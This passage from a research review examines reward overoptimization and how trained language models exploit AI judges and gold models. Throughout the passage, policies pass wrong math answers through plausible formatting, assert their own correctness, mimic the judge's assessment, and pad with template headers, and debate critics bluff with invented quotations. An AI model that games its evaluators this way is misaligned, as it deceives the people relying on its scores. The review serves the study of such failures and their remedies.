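Their model treats the gold reward as error-free. This assumption matters less for the upper bound than for the construction that reaches it. The same proof caps the gain in intended quality if quality is also normally distributed and independent across answers, with the standard deviation of quality in place of σ. But a policy that reaches the bound has gained that much gold score, and the gold model's errors determine how much of that gain is in intended quality.

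The experiments tested only the part of the formula that involves M. The team trained ten proxies of each size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, found the highest average gold score each could reach, and fitted a straight line against √(log M). With noiseless labels, the fit explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The team also tried drawing labels at random according to the difference in gold scores, which made about a third of them differ from the noiseless ones. The fit then explained about 95 to 96 percent. The fits are good, but √(log M) rises so little over this range that many slowly growing functions would look similar. The high percentages show that gold scores grow predictably with data, which could happen even if the gold model were strongly biased.

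Best-of-n moved the policy by up to about 8.0 nats in these experiments, close to the 8.4 nats of Coste and colleagues and short of the 10 nats in the original study. The evaluation used 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each. These prompts were separate from the proxies' training data, which came from 600 answers per prompt. Choosing the best of 600 answers would have moved the policy by at most log 600 − 599/600, or about 5.4 nats.

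For a normal distribution, the best of 600 answers is on average 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 8,192 is 3.8 above. A real proxy picks worse answers than these. All the answers came from an unmodified 4B model, so the 70B gold model only ranked text that a 4B model could write within a few thousand attempts. The team also tested an idealized version of reinforcement learning, but it only reweighted the same 8,192 answers. Neither method trained a policy, so neither could produce the strange text that training sometimes produces. The experiments were therefore a mild test of any competence ceiling or exploitable errors in the gold model.

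Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of all 8,192 answers for four prompts, chosen without looking at the scores. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. A ceiling in the gold model would produce this pattern, because a model that could not separate good answers from excellent ones would bunch their scores together at the top. A task on which many answers are nearly as good as possible would also produce it, and four plots are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

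### Stories judged by a 32B model

Raychev and colleagues (October 2026) did train their policies, and they varied policy size more widely than any other study in the table. Their gold model learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the more upvoted story in each pair treated as better. It matched the vote on 79 percent of held-out pairs, but those pairs had been filtered by vote margin, engagement, posting time and length, so they may be easier to rank than two stories from the same policy. The votes also record how many people liked each story, since no reader was asked to compare the two.

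The proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one. Answer-Only judges gave their verdict at once, while Thinking judges first wrote out their reasoning. During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the proxy chose between them, and an update made the chosen one more likely. Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often on human stories, at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained by Answer-Only judges reached the higher gold rating. A judge's accuracy on human stories was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would train a policy.

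That finding also bears on the gold model, which is trusted mainly for its accuracy on ordinary stories. The gold model is also an Answer-Only judge, so the shared preferences that worry Raychev and colleagues could raise the gold ratings of policies trained with Answer-Only proxies without improving their writing.

#### Larger policies peaked earlier under one kind of judge

With a 4B Thinking judge, the gold rating of the 8B policy peaked around training step 130, and that of the 4B policy around step 320. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their highest ratings when the recorded window ended, around step 460. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

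This looks like the effect that Gao and colleagues expected but did not find. The two results are not directly comparable, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence and the newer study located it by training step, and the newer study's KL records are too incomplete to convert one to the other. The training algorithms also differ, and each curve in the newer study comes from a single run. Still, the older result is no longer a good enough reason to assume that policy size does not matter.

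Under a 4B Answer-Only judge, the pattern disappeared. Larger policies got higher gold ratings, and the 8B policy peaked at step 450 with the highest rating in the study. This could mean that Answer-Only judges are more robust, or that the 8B policy found stories that Answer-Only judges in general, including the gold model, rate highly. An early decline in the gold score would at least reveal a problem, but a steady rise is compatible with both explanations.

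#### The audit

The policy trained with a 4B Answer-Only judge opened nearly all its stories with the same line. The gold model favored this policy over the matching Thinking run, but a 235B-parameter Qwen3 model preferred its stories in only 17 of 40 comparisons. When Raychev and colleagues ran the same audit on policies trained with 14B judges, the Qwen3 model preferred the side favored by the gold model in 25 of 40 pairs. Across both audits, it preferred the gold model's side in 42 of 80 pairs (95 percent confidence interval, 42 to 63 percent), which does not show a preference for either side.

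The gold ratings predict a larger advantage than the audit found. On the Elo scale, the gaps of 135 and 269 points in these two settings correspond to winning about 69 and 82 percent of comparisons. If the larger judge had shared the gold model's preferences, it should have chosen the side with the higher gold rating about 60 times out of 80. With the smallest gaps inside the ratings' confidence intervals, the expected number falls to about 50, just within the audit's margin of error. The result is mild evidence that the gold model overstated the advantage or that the two judges apply different criteria.

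The audit cannot settle which judge was right. The 235B model comes from the same family as the gold model and also gives its verdict without reasoning, so the two may share errors. Its instructions differed from the gold model's and listed originality and coherence among the criteria. It judged each pair once, in only one order. Like the gold model, it compared only two stories at a time, so it could not detect the repeated opening line.

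The audit also omitted the comparisons most relevant to a policy outgrowing the gold model. It included only 4B policies, although the 8B policy had the highest gold rating. It also compared two trained policies rather than earlier and later versions of the same policy, so it can't show whether stories improved as the gold rating rose.

### A stronger judge from another family

Instead of training a gold model, some recent studies use a commercial language model as the judge for training and a stronger one as the gold standard. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7B to 8B on medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of criteria such as "uses clear language", and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. The proxy judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The gold judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet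 4.6, cost about 20 times as much and graded answers to a separate set of test questions every 20 steps.

GPT-4o mini was not trained on Claude's labels, so it did not pick up Claude's errors from them. The two judges can still share errors for other reasons, such as similar training text. They also grade by the same rubrics, so if a rubric omits something that matters, neither will penalize an answer for lacking it.

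On the medical questions, both scores of the 8B policy rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent. By step 600 the gold score had fallen below that peak, although the proxy score had climbed to 72 percent. On the science questions, the gold score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. The proposed remedy is to leave out a random third to half of the criteria at each step, so that the policy cannot rely on satisfying the same ones. Leaving out half raised the 8B policy's gold score late in training by 7 points on science and 2 on medicine, but hardly changed the peaks. The medical difference is small for single runs, since repeating one of the 4B medical runs changed the result by about 3 points.

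#### What a falling gold curve proves

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their gold judge's scores are not ground truth, but argue that its errors cannot explain why the gold and proxy curves diverge. They reason that a judge with a fixed bias scores every checkpoint too high or too low by the same amount, which shifts the whole gold curve up or down without making it fall while the proxy curve rises.

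The argument holds if the bias is fixed, but a bias usually applies to some feature of the answers, and training changes how common that feature is. Suppose Claude marks answers built on a template 10 points lower than their content deserves. If the share of such answers rises from 10 to 90 percent during training, the gold score falls by 8 points with no change in quality. The team concedes in the paper's appendix that its claims would not hold under such a bias, and offers further evidence for the decline. Late answers from the ordinary run consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of those on the science questions hit the length limit. The team also found that dropout helped most on criteria that require substance, such as comparing findings or stating limitations, though that breakdown relies on Claude's own verdicts. The late answers themselves are better evidence,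 and they make a real decline likely.

This argument gives much less support to a rising gold curve. Both scores rose in the first 240 steps, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy was genuinely improving. That is plausible for an 8B model at the start of training, but it is especially doubtful here that the gold judge's bias stays fixed. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the proxy rewards, so any error the gold judge shares with the proxy raises both scores. A false decline is less likely because the gold judge would have to wrongly penalize something the proxy rewards. A gold score that falls while the proxy score rises is therefore fairly strong evidence of overoptimization, much stronger than the evidence of improvement when both rise. The 7-point gain from dropout calls for the same caution, although it appeared on criteria that make a mere change of style a less likely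 explanation.

### Panels of judges as the gold standard

Studies increasingly use commercial models as stand-ins for people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work on over-optimization is synthetic. For a more realistic test, it trained a 7B reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to emulate human judgment. GPT-4o is still a learned gold standard, though the paper calls the setting non-synthetic.

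Gold judges vary widely in how independent they are of the proxy. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini for the proxy reward and GPT-5 for some parts of what it calls the true reward. For parts that need to be directly comparable, it uses GPT-5 mini for both rewards. This keeps the two scores on the same scale, but any mistake the model makes in both roles does not show up in the comparison.

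In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) took their reference score from a panel of three frontier models of different families, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using the panel's unanimous verdict on each criterion. They never trained against the panel, and they described it as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. They also compared its members with human graders in medicine and science. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the members scored between 79 and 81, which is about the level of agreement among the human graders themselves.

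Requiring all three judges to agree greatly reduces wrong acceptances if the judges err independently. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10 percent of unmet criteria, and the panel counts a criterion as met only when all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts one unmet criterion in a thousand. If all three make the same mistakes, it accepts one in ten, no better than a single judge. Requiring agreement can also increase wrong rejections. If each judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of the criteria that an answer meets, independently of the others, the panel rejects 27 percent of them. The human comparison evaluates each judge separately, so it does not show how often their mistakes coincide.

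Real panels fall between these extremes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined how a panel's membership affects its choices between pairs of answers. In all four model families tested, judges favored answers from their own family, and much of this preference was related to how probable the judge found the text. A panel drawn from several families can balance such preferences. Raychev and colleagues could not do this because their policy, proxies, gold model and auditor all came from one family. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem because neither of their judges is a Qwen model.

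Another approach is to create the error deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add known biases to a judge and watch for when a policy starts to exploit them. Because they chose the biases, they can recognize that exploitation as a failure without a better judge. This method identifies only exploitation of the biases they added and does not reveal the judge's original errors.

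## Experiments scored by exact answers, with policies that match or overtake their judge

On math problems, researchers can count the errors a judge already makes, because whether a final answer is correct doesn't depend on the judge's verdict. In the experiments below, researchers train a policy on the verdicts of a language model judge that receives a problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer. They use the answer key only for evaluation.

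The judge has the role that a gold model has in a synthetic study, but here researchers can see how many wrong answers it accepts and how many right answers it rejects. (Answer keys contain mistakes too, but too few to explain the effects described here.)

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The model acted as its own judge, and the reward depended on how likely it was to answer yes to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, almost matching a run that used the answer key as the reward. When they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions turned into formulaic assertions that the answer was right. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse,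 but showing the judge the correct answer on 1 percent of problems largely did.

### A policy that overtakes its judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a policy that becomes better at the task than its judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with fixed weights that solved about 66 percent of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. For each solution, the team sampled eight verdicts from the judge and set the reward to the share that favored the policy.

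Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the reward continued to rise. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts also became steadily less informative during training, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. It counts both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything when most answers are right.

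At its peak, the policy solved almost 73 percent of the problems, while the judge used to train it solved 66 percent, so a judge can improve a policy beyond the judge's own solving ability. Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, and the policy probably had unused ability that even an imperfect reward could bring out. A gold model's competence ceiling may likewise be higher than the quality of the answers it could write itself.

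After the peak, the policy was learning to persuade the judge by adopting an authoritative tone and adding commentary written to look like the judge's own assessment. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of solutions contained such commentary. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

This persuasion carried over well to new problems. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller under the judge than under the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make similar errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more problem-specific. If so, a policy could learn an exploit from relatively few examples and use it everywhere.

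### Adding a critic

Their remedy is a form of debate. After the policy writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and the judge reads both before voting. One model plays both solver and critic under different prompts. The solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so the critic gains by exposing flaws the judge would otherwise miss.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
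|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

The comparison combines three runs without a critic and four with one, and there was only one answer-key run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training could explain some of the delay in exploitation. A run without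 a critic at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept training stable, so debate's success in this experiment depended on people noticing and blocking this exploit. The limits also leave the critic little room to explain a subtle error, and even under them it relied partly on quibbles and emphatic formatting.

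The team also weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited it faster. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With that extra turn, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. However, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate worked better than hearing from one model alone only when the judge was above a minimum level of capability. More debate may therefore not help a judge that is too weak to follow the argument.

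In another preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, although the researchers had expected a correct solution to make a wrong one easier to spot. The 32B gold model that Raychev and colleagues used for stories also compares answers in pairs, which offers no obvious protection against exploitation.

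### How the pass rate separates from accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives an exact relationship between a judge's errors and the amount by which it overstates a policy's accuracy. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, meaning the share of right answers it rejects. The answers that pass are of two kinds. Right answers that the judge accepts make up a(1 − FNR) of the total, and wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − a)FPR. Adding the two and subtracting a gives

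pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

This difference can never exceed 1 − a, because the judge can at most accept every wrong answer.

Zhou used a 4B Qwen3 model as both policy and judge on GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each problem, judged them without the answer key, and was then trained to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while its accuracy had stayed near 0.20.

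Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was about 0.036. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51, which matches the measured difference. The published false-positive rate after training, 0.906, comes from the run with the least exploitation. With that rate, the formula gives about 0.72, slightly below the three-run average of 0.735.

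Zhou scored both sets of answers with the original judge on a subset of 128 problems, and the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 on the first set to 0.89 on the second. Because the judge was the same, the rise came from changes in the answers. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the difference between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed.

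Accuracy was low because Zhou made the policy answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, accuracy was 0.84 and the final difference was only 0.09, but the judge still accepted 54 percent of wrong answers. The difference was small mainly because few answers were wrong. A judge can therefore look reliable on problems the policy finds easy and fail badly on the hardest ones. Policies don't always exploit these failures. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12B Gemma model, the pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

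#### When a judge stops teaching

A judge can make many errors and still be useful for training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the rest. If p is the share of wrong answers, their model gives

rate of change of p = −ηJp²(1 − p)²/σ

Here η sets the speed of learning, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and the judge's errors only slow the decline. When J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary at J = 0 when they trained a model on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward.

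J, which Zhou calls the judge's discrimination, fell from 0.31 to 0.06 in the main run, so by the end the judge provided almost no information about which answers were right.

An average J above zero also doesn't guarantee that training won't make accuracy collapse. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of right answers, half of ordinary wrong answers, and every answer of one rare wrong type. J starts near 0.45, and training improves accuracy at first. But the judge accepts the rare type more often than it accepts right answers, so the policy can eventually come to produce mostly that type. This would produce the rise and collapse in accuracy that Rentschler and Roberts observed.

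### Errors that fool other judges

Zhou then gave the 4B policy's answers to judges not used in its training. For each judge, the table shows the share of wrong answers it accepted and its discrimination, before and after the first round of self-training. The figures come from one run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
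| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Panel of Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Larger judges did somewhat better, but even the 14B model accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers. The errors carried over less to Llama. Part of the drop in its discrimination between right and wrong answers came from accepting fewer right answers, 65 percent instead of 75.

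The strict panel accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, hardly fewer than the 57 percent its strictest member accepted. If the three judges had erred independently, they would all have accepted about 47 percent (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65 percent. Zhou suggests that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. A policy that made its errors more plausible would then make every judge more likely to accept them, and no rule for combining votes could avoid this if an extra vote in favor never counts against an answer.

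Using the panel of three judges as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41 to 73 percent and did not improve accuracy.

### A judge that answers first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring did little, and it still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer, compare it with the policy's, and accept only a match. It then accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers, even though it could still see the policy's solution. Zhou concludes that the judge could already check these answers, but that seeing a finished solution had biased its verdict.

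Under this rule, a judge whose answer does not depend on the policy's can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on the problems the policy got wrong, which was about 7 percent here. The more often the judge and the policy make the same mistakes, the closer the rate is to that limit. When Zhou used a version of the rule as the training reward, with the policy's solution hidden from the judge, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

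Extra computation may also contribute. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first was a different model with a limit of 2,048 tokens and reasoning switched on.

The remedy fails on problems the judge cannot solve. The judge's own answer in effect serves as the answer key, so when that answer is wrong, the judge rejects every correct solution and training pushes the policy toward the judge's mistake. The judge in the DeepMind experiment solved 66 percent of its problems, so under this rule it would have rejected correct answers on about a third of them, including every problem that only the policy could solve.

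Zhou found a similar limit in programming. A 1.7B policy wrote 16 programs for each task, and a judge chose among them. When the judge was the same 1.7B model, the difference between its pass rate and the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests was 0.59. When this judge had to commit to its own solution before judging, the difference rose to 0.64. The same requirement reduced the difference from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge, and a 14B judge did no better than 0.23.

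### Does the gap or the judge set the pace?

Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their account attributes the effect to the gap in ability between the two, but the judge's own quality may matter most, whatever policy it faces. Weakening a judge cannot show which explanation is right, because it lowers the judge's quality and changes the gap at the same time.

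Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training different policies against the same judges. Wang trained a 0.5B-parameter policy and a 1.5B-parameter policy on GSM8K, each against four judges of 1.5B to 7B parameters. Wang later added three judges for the smaller policy and a 0.6B judge for the larger one, making 12 pairings. Each judge gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning first.

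Wang measured a judge's quality before training as the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The depth of exploitation is how far the policy has raised the judge's false-positive rate, as a share of the largest possible rise. If the rate rises from 20 to 60 percent, the depth is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Policies exploited better judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between judge quality and exploitation depth late in training was −0.69 (95 percent confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the gap and depth was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

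Wang chose two comparisons of the pace before running most of the experiments, and the table shows the first. The judge's lead is the log odds of its quality score minus the log odds of the policy's accuracy.

| Pairing | Judge's lead | Judge's quality | Steps to depth 0.3 | Steps to depth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 26 |
| 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 90 |

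The policy reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner with the 3B judge than with the 7B judge, even though the 3B judge was further ahead of its policy. If the gap between judge and policy determined the speed of exploitation, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to exploit. The 3.5 figure probably overstates the difference, because exploitation of the 7B judge leveled off just below 0.5 and some runs took very long to reach that depth. At a depth of 0.3, the factor is 2.6. The second comparison showed a difference in the same direction.

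Even so, Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The pairings also share policies and judges, so the confidence intervals are too narrow. Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of its resistance. Against the 0.5B policy, the depth was 0.37 for a 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7B OLMo judge.

Training on a judge never raised a pairing's average accuracy by more than 4 points. Training on the answer key raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5 points and had no clear effect on the 0.5B policy. Wang's experiments therefore show how quickly policies exploit errors that a judge already makes, but do not reproduce the rise and fall in accuracy that Kenton and colleagues found.

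#### What each study can claim

Kenton and colleagues can claim that a capable policy exploited a judge it had overtaken, and that weakening the judge made this happen faster. They cannot attribute the effect to the gap in ability between policy and judge, because they never held the judge fixed while varying the policy's ability. Wang can claim that a larger lead over the policy did not protect a judge in these small models, and that a judge's quality predicted how deep the exploitation went. But only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and that policy was barely ahead, solving 61 percent of the problems to the judge's 58.5. That pairing showed no sign of a gap effect, but exploitation in the pairing it was compared with was already near its maximum, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

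The two studies are compatible. A judge's quality could matter throughout, and the gap between policy and judge could add to the problem once the policy is well ahead. Testing this would require one fixed judge and a range of policies, from weaker than the judge to much stronger. Wang compared two policy sizes under the same judges and got mixed results.

Other work suggests that being stronger than the policy may not protect a judge from being fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* found that, on open-ended tasks, an 8B Llama policy could learn to fool much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, given enough training.

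A judge's overall accuracy also doesn't reliably predict whether a policy will exploit it. For each type of bad answer, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the policy initially produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the type with the highest product. Ranking the types by the judge's false-positive rate alone identified the right one in only 6. When the team compared two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. The setting is unusual, because the judges could see the correct answer and the team had used fine-tuning to make the bad answers more common. But the result explains how a good judge can fail quickly if the few bad answers it accepts are ones the policy already tends to produce.

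In the same study, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most answers in a group fail, GRPO gives a large reward to the rare one that the judge accepts, even if it is wrong. Developers create these conditions when they train a strong policy on problems it can barely solve.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a 1.7B policy with a 26B judge whose scores they had adjusted to match the actual probability of a correct answer. Accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for training on the answer key, and they saw no sign of exploitation. Random rewards raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. But training lasted only 100 steps, and Rentschler and Roberts's policy had also matched training on the answer key before it collapsed. On problems the policy mostly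 failed, the judge estimated a 28 percent chance of success when the true rate was 17 percent. The work comes from FuturixAI, the company that built the judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. If they are right, a better judge only delays exploitation. Exploitation of Wang's best judge leveled off well short of the maximum, but the runs lasted at most 250 steps, too short to test the hypothesis.

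### From mathematics to gold models

In all these experiments, the policy trained directly on the judge's verdicts, whereas in a synthetic study the gold model influences the policy only through the proxy. The results above therefore probably overstate how fast a policy would learn to exploit the gold model. The size of the overstatement depends on how well exploits transfer from one evaluator to another.

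The evidence is mixed on whether wrong answers that fool one judge also fool another. Wang tested a 3B Llama judge on wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly worked on the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly worked. A weak proxy may therefore lead a policy to exploits too crude to fool the gold model. Zhou's policy made ordinary-looking mistakes, which transferred between judges much better. Neither experiment used a judge trained on another judge's labels, whereas in synthetic overoptimization studies the proxy is usually trained on the gold model's labels.

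In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained 7B and 8B models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a judge's verdict as the reward. When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model mostly learned that answer for that question alone. Errors about a whole kind of question spread much further. One judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused to name 98 percent of the such capitals it had known. The model went further than its judge, withholding most of the answers the judge would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, which did not show in overall accuracy.

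When Yue and Vance rewarded long answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A proxy trained on a gold model's labels may similarly pick up the gold model's consistent preferences for certain topics or styles more easily than its isolated mistakes. This is an inference, because Yue and Vance trained policies, not proxies. Consistent preferences are also the errors that a policy can exploit most widely.

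*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to testing the whole chain from gold judge to training judge to policy. Its training judges learned from the reasoning of a gold-standard judge, which then evaluated the policies. According to Wang's summary, policies trained with these reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge partly by producing adversarial outputs. This suggests that training against a proxy can lead a policy to answers that exploit the gold model.

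Open-ended tasks also lack the simple division into right and wrong that makes Zhou's formula measurable. Two essays can both be good without being equally good, and a judge cannot check an essay by writing its own and looking for an exact match. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That judge would be a gold model. A 14B Qwen3 model had this role when Zhou trained a policy on the three-judge panel. It was larger than any judge on the panel and took no part in the reward. The share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 56 to 85 percent, so its verdicts alone would have shown a large improvement even though accuracy did not change.

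## The statistics of checking an evaluator as the policy improves

A researcher could check the gold model every few hundred training steps by collecting fresh answers from the policy, getting trusted labels for them from an answer key or an expert, and measuring how well the gold model separates good answers from bad ones. Worse separation may mean that the policy has outgrown the gold model, but the policy's mistakes also change as it improves, and this change alone can make even a perfect evaluator appear to fail.

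### How a perfect evaluator can appear to fail

The usual measure of separation is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An evaluator with an AUC of 1 scores every right answer above every wrong one, and random scoring would give 0.5. Wang measured judge quality with an AUC.

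Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied evaluators that check one part of a task. On GSM8K math problems, they counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and in a box. One evaluator scored only whether the answer was boxed. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42 to 98 percent and the success rate from 30 to 65 percent, while the evaluator's AUC against overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The evaluator still separated successes from unboxed answers, the failures it was meant to catch, with an AUC above 0.99.

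The explanation is a weighted average. Let q be the share of failures that already meet the evaluator's condition, which here means wrong answers in a box. Pick one success and one failure at random. With probability 1 − q the failure is unboxed, and the chance that the success outscores it is the own-failure AUC. With probability q the failure is boxed, and the chance is the cross AUC. Together,

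AUC = (1 − q) × own-failure AUC + q × cross AUC

An evaluator that perfectly detects whether an answer is boxed has an own-failure AUC of 1. Its cross AUC is 1/2, because it gives all boxed answers the same score, right or wrong. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that are boxed. Before training, q was 0.16, which gives an AUC of 0.92. The policy then learned to box its answers, which left few failures that the evaluator could detect. This raised q to 0.96 and lowered the AUC given by the formula to 0.52.

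A researcher who knows only the overall AUC and q can still bound the own-failure AUC, since the cross AUC must lie between 0 and 1. Before training, the own-failure AUC is at least (0.92 − 0.16)/0.84, or 0.90. After training, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Cieślak and Łubiński show that the range is this wide whenever q is at least as large as both the overall AUC and 1 − AUC.

The check can even favor a worse evaluator. In a second task, a language model designed rocket engines that had to be feasible to build and also hit a target mass. A learned evaluator of feasibility had an own-failure AUC of 0.966, compared with 1 for an exact calculation. But it tended to score designs of the right mass slightly higher, which gave it a cross AUC of 0.519. At q = 0.97, its overall AUC was 0.532, higher than the exact calculation's 0.515.

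### Keeping the failures

Developers who see the AUC fall may retrain the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs, but this can make the evaluator much worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with policies that proposed software for processing heart recordings and an evaluator that checked whether the software would stay within limits on memory and processing time. The evaluator was essentially perfect at first. After they retrained it on a trained policy's outputs, labeled by overall success, its AUC for the limits on the original policy's outputs fell by about 0.1 when it was a neural network and by more than 0.4 when it was a set of decision trees. Correct labels for the limits did not always prevent the loss, because the trained policy broke the limits too rarely for the evaluator to learn from its outputs. Adding an equal number of the original policy's outputs prevented the loss in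 all four settings.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) reports a similar problem in robot control. In three generations of one run, retraining a success classifier without examples of failure left it unable to detect the next policy's failures.

The remedy is to save a fixed set of failures that the evaluator should catch, test the evaluator on them directly, and include them in any retraining. Building this set early requires much less labeling. Finding 100 unboxed failures takes about 120 labeled failures when q is 0.16, but 2,500 when q is 0.96.

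### Applying the result to a gold model

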